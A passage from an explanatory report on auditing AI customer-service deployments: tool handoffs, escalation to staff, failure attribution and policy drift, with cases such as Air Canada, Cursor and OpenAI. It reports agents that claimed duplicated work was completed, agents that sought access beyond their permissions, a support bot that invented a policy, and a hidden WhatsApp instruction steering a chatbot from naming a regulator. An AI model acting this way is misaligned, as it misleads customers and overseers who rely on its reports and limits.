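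The tool carried out two valid instructions, and $90 is below the $100 limit for a case. According to the blueprint's record for this handoff, the tool confirms a payment by returning a payment number. If the reply is lost, the number is lost too, and the blueprint has no other arrow through which the model could learn whether the money was sent. The record also lists both delays and refusals as reasons for the model to escalate, but the retailer had told it to escalate only refusals, and nobody had written an instruction for when no reply arrives. An auditor can find both gaps by asking, for every return arrow, what happens if the reply never arrives.

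The obvious repair is a lookup that lets the model check for a payment before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works, using 25,930 simulated tasks in which nine models charged customers, sent emails and opened tickets. Li caused faults on purpose and kept a ledger of what the services had really done. (The refund operation in the simulation was safe to repeat, unlike the invented retailer's, so the duplicates came from other actions.)

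When a service completed an action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5 percent of tasks, because they usually checked first. When the service returned a misleading 500 error, they repeated 8 percent of actions that had already succeeded, and two weaker models repeated 47 percent. When the original request was still in progress, the strongest models duplicated it in 56 percent of tasks. They checked, found no result and tried again, and then the first request also went through.

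Li proves that checking can't solve this unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose the first refund request has either vanished or been delayed. Until a delayed payment shows up, lookups return nothing in either case. A model that always completes vanished refunds must retry within some time *T*. If the delayed payment takes longer than *T* plus the delay before a lookup can show it, the model will retry before it finds out. Waiting two minutes worked almost perfectly when requests always took 90 seconds. When they took between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16 percent of tasks.

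A better fix is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. In Li's tests, adding keys to every action that was unsafe to repeat cut duplicates from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 retries that reused a slow request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second.

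Small changes in wording can affect whether a model reuses the right key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) showed models a valid key and an invalid one. When the prompt described the invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 trials. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", the model did so in 39 of the 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models got all 40 right with either wording. Having the harness attach the key seems safer than leaving this to the model.

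The blueprint can show that a key is missing, but not how often a customer will be paid twice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the retailer adds a lookup but no key, and makes 20,000 automatic refunds a month, of which one in 1,000 times out. At Li's rates, the same blueprint would describe a system that makes about one double payment in ten months if all 20 monthly timeouts were lost replies, and one that makes about 11 every month if the payments were all still in progress.

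Traces can mislead here too, because Li's agents reported the work as completed in 90 percent of the tasks with a duplicate. Some retries may not come from the model, since many harnesses repeat failed requests automatically. When Li added automatic retries, the share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent, and the models never saw the errors that triggered the retries. The auditor therefore needs the harness's retry settings and the retailer's payment records as well as the chat model's trace.

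### How many failures lie at handoffs

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues developed in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Their study covered seven frameworks for building teams of agents and more than 200 tasks, and involved six expert annotators. MAST sorts 14 types of failure into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which cites a set of 1,642 MAST traces labelled by a language model, matches these groups to the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for finished work.

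That match is too simple for an auditor to use in counting handoff failures. MAST classes repeated steps as a system design failure, although the double refund arose at a handoff. It classes a contradiction between an agent's reasoning and its action as misalignment between agents, although this can happen to an agent working alone. Repeated steps made up about a sixth of the failures, while withheld information and ignored input, the two types that most clearly belong to handoffs, together made up less than 3 percent. But a missing item is hard to notice in a trace, and *AppSci-Bench* found losses in almost a tenth of builds when the items to look for were known exactly.

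Many failures happen inside one agent. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports on 486 failed runs that people had annotated, 400 from a customer-service benchmark and 86 from a coding benchmark. Reasoning was the most common point of failure in both, at 60.7 and 57.1 percent respectively. The paper suggests that agents mainly misinterpreted the context they had built up. The arrows on a blueprint would not show that a chat model had read the correct rule and misapplied it, so the auditor needs other tests to find such errors.

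The same symptom can have either cause, and the auditor can usually tell which by checking what information the agent had when it acted.

| Failure | At a handoff when | Inside one agent when |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or altered information | The sender left it out or weakened it | The agent received it and overlooked it |
| Misread error | The code does not say whether the action happened | The code was clear |
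| Repeated action | The reply was lost or late | The agent had the confirmation and acted again |
| Wrong order | Nothing made the step wait for its input | The agent had every input and chose badly |
| Unchecked result | Nobody had the job or the means of checking | The agent had both and did not check |
| Task left undone | Each agent's instructions left it to the other | The owner was clear and forgot |

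### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a case fails, someone has to find where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Three experts looked for the "decisive error" in each, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent about 84 hours and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their answers. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in 14.2 percent.

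Newer methods are much better, at least on short logs. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports identifying the right agent in 71.2 percent of cases and the right step in 55.2 percent on the automatically generated systems in Zhang and colleagues' collection, whose logs have at most ten steps. On the hand-built system, where logs run to as many as 130 steps, its method found the right step in 29.3 percent of cases. Even the older methods were better at identifying which agent caused the most failures across many logs than at explaining a single failure. That could help an auditor rank fail points without relying on the result for any single case.

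Some of the progress may also reflect how researchers build their tests. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor collection, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run so that the cause is known. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that inserted errors can be identifiable from their wording alone. In one part of the collection, a simple word-based classifier that read each step on its own found the faulty step in all 311 runs, while GPT-4.1, given the whole log, found it in 58.8 percent. On another benchmark, a similar classifier correctly identified 65.7 percent of inserted errors but only 20 percent of natural ones. An auditor would do well to test an attribution tool on the deployment's own past failures before relying on it.

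A deeper problem with looking for one faulty step is that it can miss flaws in the tool's design. In the double refund, the decisive error is the model's second call, since escalating at that point would have saved $45. The missing key can't count as the decisive error because it isn't a step that any agent took. Yet for slow requests and requests delivered twice, Li found that the tool's contract (what it promises about repeats and lookups) accounted for 81 percent of the explained variation in duplicates, while the choice of model accounted for 8 percent. A retailer that replaced the model would probably still refund some customers twice.

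Researchers sometimes exclude such cases. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. This makes sense for a study of agents, but an auditor of the whole deployment should keep such runs. The approach in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is more useful for audits. Because blame can be ambiguous, it collects judgements and reasons from several experts. The retailer's software and payments teams might well disagree about the kettle, and the audit should include both views as evidence.

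### Agents that choose their own steps

A blueprint shows steps in order, which suits agents whose sequence of tasks is fixed beforehand, as it was for most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. Other agents decide on their steps as they go, so a diagram of one fixed sequence could mislead readers about what the agent will do. For these deployments, the auditor can draw what the agent is permitted to do, with the limits on each tool, and then add the paths that are common in its traces.

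A limit that a tool enforces holds on every path. If the refund tool adds up the payments in a case and stops at $100, the order of the model's calls doesn't matter. If it checks each call separately against that limit, ten calls could pay out $1,000. The auditor can find out which is true by reading the tool's code, without having to predict the model's behavior. A limit that exists only in the prompt deserves less trust. In Fournier and colleagues' calculator, the manager used tools that its instructions prohibited.

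The common paths are easier to draw than one might expect because agents' actions follow regular patterns. Cho and colleagues found that knowing the previous action removed 51 to 68 percent of the uncertainty about the next one. On the datasets tested, their diagrams also rejected at least 99.9 percent of real sequences whose steps had been shuffled. The small size of the diagrams is only weak evidence of regularity, because the method would also produce a small diagram for an erratic agent with few tools.

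An auditor needs more traces to observe every transition than to observe a single one. By Cho and colleagues' formula, a 95 percent chance of observing all *r* possible transitions, each present in at least a share *p* of traces, requires about ln(*r*/0.05)/*p* traces. For a coding agent with 51 transitions and *p* of 1 percent, that is 693 traces. The formula assumes that traces are independent and does not cover transitions rarer than *p*.

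For a chat model, the user's side of the conversation belongs on the map too. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) labels each turn with what the user and the agent did, such as asking for confirmation, and gives different wordings of the same act the same label. The method needs only session records, so an auditor could use it even if the supplier shared nothing about how the model works.

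A map of tools, limits and common paths still has serious gaps. Paths can change with the wording of a request. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents mostly contacted others when the task said who held the missing documents, and often contacted nobody when it did not. Traces of past requests may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when customers word their requests differently. Agents facing impossible tasks also sometimes looked for routes outside their permissions, such as reaching web services when their web access was restricted. A map of permitted tools would omit these routes, so the auditor has to check what the network and passwords actually allow.

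An agent that stays on the map can still be unsafe. The second kettle payment used a permitted tool, stayed within its limit, and followed a path that would be normal if the first payment had really failed. To catch it, the auditor has to check the payment records to see whether the first payment went through.

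## Handoffs between AI and human staff

A person who takes over a case has to read it, understand it and decide what to do, whereas a tool returns a payment number or an error. An escalation has five parts, each of which can fail: the trigger, the information the AI component passes on, the wait in a queue, the decision by a person with enough authority, and the return of the outcome to the customer and the AI component. In the coffee-machine case, the trigger worked, but the summary, the queue and the agent's lack of authority all contributed to the refusal.

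### When a case should go to a person

A model can miss an escalation, make a needless one, or make the right one too late. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) works out how the first two errors trade off. Suppose the model has a probability *p* of being right, a mistake costs *E*, and a person's time costs *L*. Acting alone costs (1 − *p*)*E* on average, so the model should escalate when that is more than *L*, which happens when *p* is below 1 − *L*/*E*. In an invented example, if a mishandled refund costs the retailer $20 and a staff member's time costs $5, the model should escalate when it is less than 75 percent sure. If a mishandled fraud report costs $250, the threshold rises to 98 percent.

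DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind, then asked it to act on its own prediction or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the rule's accuracy was about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, escalated half the time when it was about 91 percent. Without the accuracy figure, the models overestimated themselves in 66 percent of comparisons.

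A new model may therefore follow the same diagram as the old one and still send staff far more cases, or far fewer. Instructions may not fix this. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, its share of correct choices rose only from 62.0 to 63.9 percent. The share reached 78.8 percent when they also let the model reason at length. Training on worked calculations made its choices almost perfect, but only while the prompt contained the accuracy figure, which a retailer would rarely have for an individual customer. The models were small by current standards and the tasks involved no customers, so the retailer would need to measure its own model.

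*SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, offers a way to count the errors. One check uses the whole conversation to determine whether the customer needed a person. Another uses only the last reply to determine whether it connected the customer with one. A promise that a human agent will be in touch counts as a connection, but a phone number doesn't. The coffee-machine case would pass because the check doesn't cover what happens after the promise.

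The usual measures of escalation are precision, the share of escalations that were necessary, and recall, the share of necessary escalations that took place. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions distressed customers and routes them to help, and reports more than 90 percent on both. Suppose a service has 10,000 chats a month and 500 of them need a person. At 90 percent on both measures, the agent would miss 50 of these and escalate 50 other chats needlessly. If only 50 chats needed a person, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 46 percent. A test set full of distressed customers can therefore make an agent look more precise than it would be in an ordinary month.

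Some triggers don't depend on the model's judgement of itself. In *Agentic Metacognition*, Xu (2025) proposes a second program that watches for repeated identical tool calls, long delays and tasks that need human judgement. Xu suggests three identical calls as a possible limit, which would not have stopped the double refund because that took only two. In a test of this design, failures fell from 124 in 512 runs to 85 in 517, but the program made only three handoffs. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, so the test provides little evidence about escalation.

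### Escalations that come too late

The most detailed measurements of timing come from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed an experiment that Alibaba ran there in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard requests, while they dealt with all other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. A monitoring program passed a chat to the supervising worker when it detected a request the AI could not handle or a customer who was becoming frustrated. Supervising workers could also step in unprompted.

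The AI agent started 11,069 chats, and a person took over 65 percent of them. Wang and colleagues compared the chats that people took over, and separately the rest, with similar chats that workers in the other group handled alone.

| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Customers who made contact again within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program detected a request beyond the AI | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
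| Program detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Staff could usually rescue a chat when the AI had reached the limit of its abilities. They did much worse with frustrated customers, whom the AI tended to hand over late. In those chats, staff sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 when the AI had reached its limit, and they were less active in asking for information and offering solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that staff put in less effort because they thought these chats could not be saved.

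Part of the difference probably comes from how the chats were selected. The program chose these chats because the customers were already unhappy, while the comparison chats would have included plenty of calm customers. The workers who stepped in early may also have chosen chats they expected to save. Low ratings alone don't show that a handoff was bad, since ratings fell nearly as much when nobody took over. The experiment is also more than two years old, so staff may need to step in less often with current models.

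The auditor can note on the blueprint, beside the arrow to the human agents, how many messages customers usually send the chat model before escalation. If frustrated customers typically send twelve and customers with technical problems send four, the retailer has a reason to check the escalation trigger before it retrains its staff.

### What the person receives

Some companies that sell customer-service software have built ways to pass context from the AI to the person who takes over. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes three examples. Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes on the conversation history and relevant variables, Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole email thread. None of these examples shows that the person who receives the context has understood it.

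A longer handoff record isn't always more useful to the person receiving it. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites research on junior doctors who were preparing to hand over patients. The longer a piece of information took to verify, the more likely they were to rely on memory, and they made more errors as a result. A customer-service agent given a long chat log and a four-line summary may well read only the summary. AI agents seem to have less trouble with length. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, a new agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent that had been present for the events. That result may not apply to a person with a dozen cases to settle in a morning.

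An auditor can reasonably start with Xu's list of what to pass on: the customer's original request, the full conversation, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for the handoff. An agent can read the request and the reason in a few seconds and consult the rest when something looks odd. But this works only if those two items are accurate enough for the agent to notice when a case is unusual.

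### The lost fraud report

In another invented case, a customer finds a $260 camera among their orders and writes to the chat model six days after delivery to ask for a refund. They say that they never ordered it, that it went to an address they don't recognise, and that they think somebody has got into their account. The chat model looks up the refund rule, finds that the request is in time and above $100, and escalates it with the reason "customer did not want the item".

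The queue is short this time, and an agent opens the case the next morning. The agent sees what looks like an ordinary refund request and replies that the retailer will pay once the customer returns the camera, which the customer doesn't have. The staff manual's page on fraud requires agents to lock the account and alert the payments team, but nothing in the summary suggests fraud, so the agent doesn't consult it. That evening the thief uses the same account to order a $310 phone.

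Unlike the coffee-machine summary, which had no place for the missing date, this summary has a place for the reason, but the chat model filled it with something true and almost useless. Asking the human agents what they need would not reveal the problem, because they need a reason and they get one. The auditor has to compare the summary with the customer's own words. Sun and colleagues saw messages between AI agents weaken in a similar way.

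The trigger for escalation made the problem harder to notice. The chat model escalated the case because of the camera's price, so it looked like any other expensive refund. If the camera had cost $60, the chat model would have paid the refund itself and nobody would have locked the account. A report of fraud needs a separate trigger, summary field, and arrow to the payments team.

A random sample of cases might not reveal any of this. If 6 of the 600 cases escalated in a quarter involve fraud, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60 percent of the time. The auditor would do better to search the chat logs for phrases such as "never ordered" and "not my address" and then check what the agents received in those cases.

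One easy fix is to copy the customer's main sentence into the summary unchanged. Another is to show the customer the summary before the chat model sends it. This moves the summary above the blueprint's line of visibility, so the customer, who knows what happened, can correct it.

### Queues, authority and the way back

Needless escalations can harm customers whose own cases the model handled correctly. Suppose the retailer's agents can settle 12 escalated cases a day and 10 arrive. A more cautious model adds 4 needless ones each day. The backlog grows by 2 cases a day, and after 12 working days a new case has to wait two days. The coffee-machine customer missed a refund because of a wait that long. An auditor who looked only at the trigger might have approved the change as a safety improvement.

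A long queue may also lead to worse decisions, but the Taobao experiment can't show how much worse. Workers had an average of 3.14 chats open at once, and the AI agent did not clearly change that number. Wang and colleagues also measured ratings and repeat contacts rather than wrong decisions. Workers who supervised the AI switched away less often from the chats they handled entirely themselves, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher, which hints that attention matters. To measure errors directly, the retailer could add test cases with known answers to the queue in quiet and busy weeks and compare workers' error rates.

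How a company pays its staff can also affect their effort. Alibaba paid staff per chat for the chats it considered suitable for AI, and added a bonus for quality only on other chats. A worker who took over a difficult chat from the AI would have had little financial reason to spend long on it. Service blueprints don't usually show pay, but an auditor could note it beside the human agents' row.

An agent who opens the case needs the authority to do something useful with it. If they can only apply the same rule as the chat model, the escalation adds a wait but no judgement. The auditor can ask agents what they would do if they thought the manual gave the wrong answer, whom they would call, and when they last did so. If nobody can remember an exception, there may be very little human review in practice, even though the retailer's diagram shows it.

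The chat model then needs to receive the outcome, but according to the handoff record for the refund service, it receives nothing after an escalation. When the customer with the unwanted camera writes again to explain that they never had it, the model may find only that the order is awaiting a return, and repeat the return instructions. On Taobao, customers made contact again about the same problem within a week after 43 percent of chats. The chat model needs at least the agent's decision, the reason for it, and a way to reopen the case with the same agent.

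### Staff who carry out automated decisions

Sometimes the AI component makes the decision and a person carries it out in front of the customer. Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Frontstage Mediation Work*, studied this arrangement at Shucle, a South Korean ride-pooling service that Hyundai Motor Group runs. Software matches the passengers, chooses the route and the order of stops, and estimates arrival times. Drivers employed by the operator do the rest. Since several passengers share each vehicle, a route that is efficient overall can still annoy a passenger whose trip it lengthens.

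Sohn and colleagues interviewed 16 drivers in two cities, 18 to 22 months after the service started there. The drivers had been in the job for about 15 months on average. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, beginning with daily routines and then following whatever the driver brought up. The researchers grouped the incidents from the interviews into four practices by which drivers made the software's decisions acceptable to passengers.

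Drivers anticipated trouble before passengers complained. One began watching passengers in the rear-view mirror as soon as a detour appeared on the screen. Drivers also absorbed passengers' frustration over delays the drivers had not caused. "I apologize like I'm the one who's late," one told the interviewers. The interviewers also heard that passengers might delete the app if drivers didn't absorb this frustration.

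Passengers also wanted explanations, which drivers had to give without knowing how the software had reached its decision. When a new pickup changed the route, one driver mentioned the extra passenger, while another said the new route was the most efficient overall. Finally, drivers adjusted how they carried out the decisions by taking shortcuts or letting people out near the official stop. More worryingly, one driver said of accumulated delays, "I just start speeding to make up for the lost time."

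In these situations, the routing software's decisions were valid by its own standards, so testing it would not have revealed a fault. Sohn and colleagues found that the drivers' work did not appear in performance metrics, system logs or job descriptions. A log might record that a driver left the planned route but not why, so the driver could look disobedient.

Interviews and shadowing can reveal this work even when the software hasn't recorded it. An auditor in the vehicle would hear the apologies and explanations, but would probably miss the anticipation, which has no outward sign, unless they asked the driver about it afterwards. They would probably also miss the speeding, since few drivers would speed with an auditor on board. A driver is more likely to mention speeding in an interview, provided they trust the interviewer.

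This is one small study of one service, and it presents the concept as preliminary. The researchers recruited some of the drivers through on-site managers, and the interviews can't show how often each practice occurs. Even without frequencies, an auditor can tell that speeding is dangerous, and drivers had a reason to take the risk because passengers' ratings counted towards their evaluations. Whenever a driver calmed a passenger who was annoyed by the route, the operator also lost a chance to learn about the problem.

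Sohn and colleagues warn against making this work visible by turning it into more metrics or surveillance. They would rather operators reconsider who explains automated decisions, how much discretion staff have, and who is accountable for the results. The warning applies to auditors too. The invented audit found three refunds that agents had paid against the manual. If the auditor named those agents, their manager might well stop the practice, and customers would be worse off. The auditor can draw the practice in the agents' row, mark it as missing from the manual, and leave out the names. It also helps to agree before the interviews that managers will not see the notes.

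### A flagged account at OpenAI

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible misuse involving violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but did not contact the police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban in February, soon after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Police said the account's owner had killed eight people, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then herself.

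The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Some of them urged the company's leaders to do so, but the leaders decided against it, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, which cited the same report.

OpenAI says the case did not meet its criteria. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time. The company has also argued that alerting the police more broadly could cause unintended harm. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, a method and a time.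 Under the new criteria, the company would refer the same account to the police. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended contacting the Canadian police and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had taken part in the original decision, and denied that public relations had played any role. The claims about who overruled whom remain unproven. By November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI had asked a federal judge to dismiss them all, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the US Constitution's protection of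 speech covers conversations with chatbots (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

Both sides accept that the trigger worked and the case reached human reviewers, but they disagree about the next handoff, from those reviewers to whoever had the authority to call the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current path. Trained staff assess flagged conversations in context, the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. An auditor drawing that path would want to know who makes the final decision, what happens when reviewers disagree with it, and where the company records the recommendation and the reasons. A dated record of all this would settle much of what the two sides now dispute.

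A blueprint could not determine where the threshold should have been. OpenAI says the decision was correct under the criteria of June 2025 but would be wrong under the later ones. These facts also don't show whether calling the police that summer would have prevented a shooting the following February.

The handoff from the ban decision to the detection system failed more clearly. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the account's owner opened a second account, and the company discovered it only after her name became public. A blueprint would show an arrow from the ban to the detection system, and the auditor would ask how anyone knew that the system worked.

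## Policies that are applied in several places

When a company changes a rule, as OpenAI did with its criteria for contacting the police, it has to change every copy of that rule. In an AI deployment, the copies are spread across documents, prompts and program code, and different teams maintain them. If people update only some of the copies, the deployment starts to apply different versions of the same rule, a problem called policy drift.

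The invented retailer's refund window could appear in six places. Customers read it in the published policy, the chat model gets it from the text the retrieval tool returns, and human agents get it from the staff manual. The system prompt might repeat it, the output filter might check messages against it, and the refund tool might refuse payments outside it. Suppose someone copies each change from the published policy into the other five places, and each copy has a 95 percent chance of being right on the day the change takes effect. If the mistakes are independent, all five copies are right only about 77 percent of the time.

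### A refund window cut from 30 days to 14

Suppose the retailer cuts the refund window from 30 days to 14. The legal team edits the published policy. The payments team adds a check to the refund tool that blocks refunds more than 14 days after delivery. The software team adds a check to the output filter that blocks any message mentioning a refund window other than 14 days. Nobody updates the text that the retrieval tool searches, because the contractor who maintained it has left. The staff manual also keeps the 30-day rule until its next edition.

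A customer who bought a $60 toaster after the change asks for a refund on day 20. The chat model looks up the rule, gets the old text, and replies that the request is in time and the $60 is on its way. The filter lets this through because the message doesn't mention a number of days. The refund tool then counts 20 days and rejects the refund.

The chat model has instructions to escalate refusals, so it writes another message explaining that the 30-day policy covers the toaster and that a human agent will look into the problem. This time the filter finds the wrong number and blocks the message. The retailer's software puts a case in the agents' queue only after the customer has received the message about the escalation, so no agent sees this one. The customer, who has just read that the money is coming, gets a stock reply that the chat can't help with this request.

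The filter missed the promise that did the harm and blocked the message that might have repaired it, but its log records a successful block. A benchmark of how well agents follow policies might also miss the problem, since the chat model followed the policy it received. If the retailer gets 20,000 small refund requests a month and a tenth of them come between days 15 and 30, the chat model makes 2,000 false promises a month.

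If the toaster had cost $120, the chat model would have escalated the request at once, without mentioning a window. An agent using the old manual would have paid as long as the case reached them by day 30. The retailer would be giving customers 30 days for expensive items and 14 for cheap ones, although nobody had decided to do so.

A rule can also go unenforced when each team assumes the other's layer enforces it. Suppose the published policy excludes opened earphones from refunds. The software team doesn't have the chat model ask whether the customer opened them, because it believes the refund tool checks the product. The payments team has the tool check only dates and amounts, because it believes the chat model has already ruled out excluded products. The retailer then refunds opened earphones, and neither team sees an error.

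### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes a customer who encountered contradictory versions of the airline's refund rule. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The reply linked to a page on the site that ruled out applications after travel.

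Moffatt relied on the chatbot, booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. Moffatt had also telephoned the airline on the day of the death. An employee estimated the reduced fare, but there is no evidence that they explained when to apply. The following February, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue to update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

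The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had negligently given them inaccurate or misleading information, and that they had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it.

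Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them. Rivers ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

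It is unclear whether this was drift, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The chatbot may have used an outdated copy of the rule or one that was wrong from the start. The legal lesson for a retailer is much the same in both cases, at least where regulators take a similar view. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that British businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued guidance in November 2026, and according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), a business there can be responsible if its chatbot promises a refund policy it does not offer.

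The British guidance gives an example similar to the toaster case: an AI agent does not always take account of a business's extended returns policy. It recommends that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, and that the business quickly refine the prompts and workflows if there is a problem. The reviewer would need to check the exchanges against the current published policy, because the toaster chat looks fine to anyone who remembers the 30-day rule. Refining the prompt might not help, since the wrong number was in the retrieved text.

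### Invented and hidden rules

In April 2025, users of the AI code editor Cursor were logged out when they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how users who asked customer support about this got an email from "Sam", a bot, which called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The bot had made up the policy. Some users reported cancelling their subscriptions.

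Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologised and wrote that it had no such policy. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes posts in which Truell blamed the logouts on a bug that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. The company now labels AI replies in its email support. Customers can therefore see when a reply comes from AI, but the labels don't prevent a bot from inventing another rule. An invented rule can also hide a fault, because customers who believe a bug is company policy have less reason to report it.

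Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, reports a case from October 2026 in which the software company Redact read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre. It found 102 blocks of text that never appeared on screen, spread across 80 of the pages. WhatsApp told the magazine WIRED that these were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug had put them in the pages.

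Most of the instructions were harmless, but one was for people who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. It told the chatbot to explain how long WhatsApp takes to delete unused accounts, and not to recommend contacting a data protection authority. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they can complain to one.

Somebody wrote that instruction deliberately, so it was not just an outdated copy. WhatsApp said it did not want its chatbots to offer legal advice. That is reasonable for most legal questions, but mentioning a right that the company publishes hardly seems like advice. By October 18, WhatsApp had removed the hidden text from the pages. An auditor would still want to know whether the chatbot gets the same instruction by another route and how often the chatbot has followed it, which the text alone can't show.

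### One rule, copy by copy

To look for drift, the auditor can take one rule from the blueprint's policy row and list all its copies. The invented example below lists the copies of the refund window as they stand after the change.

| Copy | Window | How it counts | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | 14 days | Delivery to request | Legal team |
| Retrieved text | 30 days | Delivery to request | Nobody |
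| System prompt | No number; follow the retrieved rule | As in the retrieved text | Software team |
| Output filter | 14 days | Does not count; blocks other numbers | Software team |
| Refund tool | 14 days | Delivery to payment | Payments team |
| Staff manual | 30 days | Delivery to agent's decision | Customer-service manager |

This list makes it easy to see the mismatched numbers, the missing owner, and the difference in counting that led to the coffee-machine refusal. A search for the number 30 would not have revealed that difference. For Air Canada, a similar list would have put the chatbot's rule next to the contradictory one on the web page. Cursor's login policy would not have been on any list, because there was no document to copy it from. To find invented rules, an auditor has to sample what the bot has told customers and ask for the document behind each rule.

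The auditor should collect each copy from the place where the deployment uses it. For the retrieved text, the auditor should run the chat model's query and read the result, since the collection may contain both the old page and the new one. The auditor can then try the same request on every layer. Requests made on day 10 or day 40 would get the same answer everywhere if staff handled them immediately, but a request made on day 20 would get different answers from different layers.

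One repair is to store the window as a single setting that the retrieved text, the filter and the tool all use. A typo in that setting would then affect all three without causing a mismatch that someone might notice, so somebody has to check the setting against the published policy. If the retailer keeps separate copies, it should update the retrieved text before the refund tool when it shortens the window, and the tool before the text when it lengthens the window. That way, the tool can always issue the refunds that the chat model offers.

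The Competition and Markets Authority tells businesses to consider the terms of their contracts with customers, including extended returns periods. A customer who ordered under the 30-day policy before it changed may still have a right to 30 days, in which case the refund tool would be wrong to refuse them on day 20. The list therefore needs another column for which orders each copy of the policy covers, and the tool needs the order date as well as the delivery date.

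### How well the filter works

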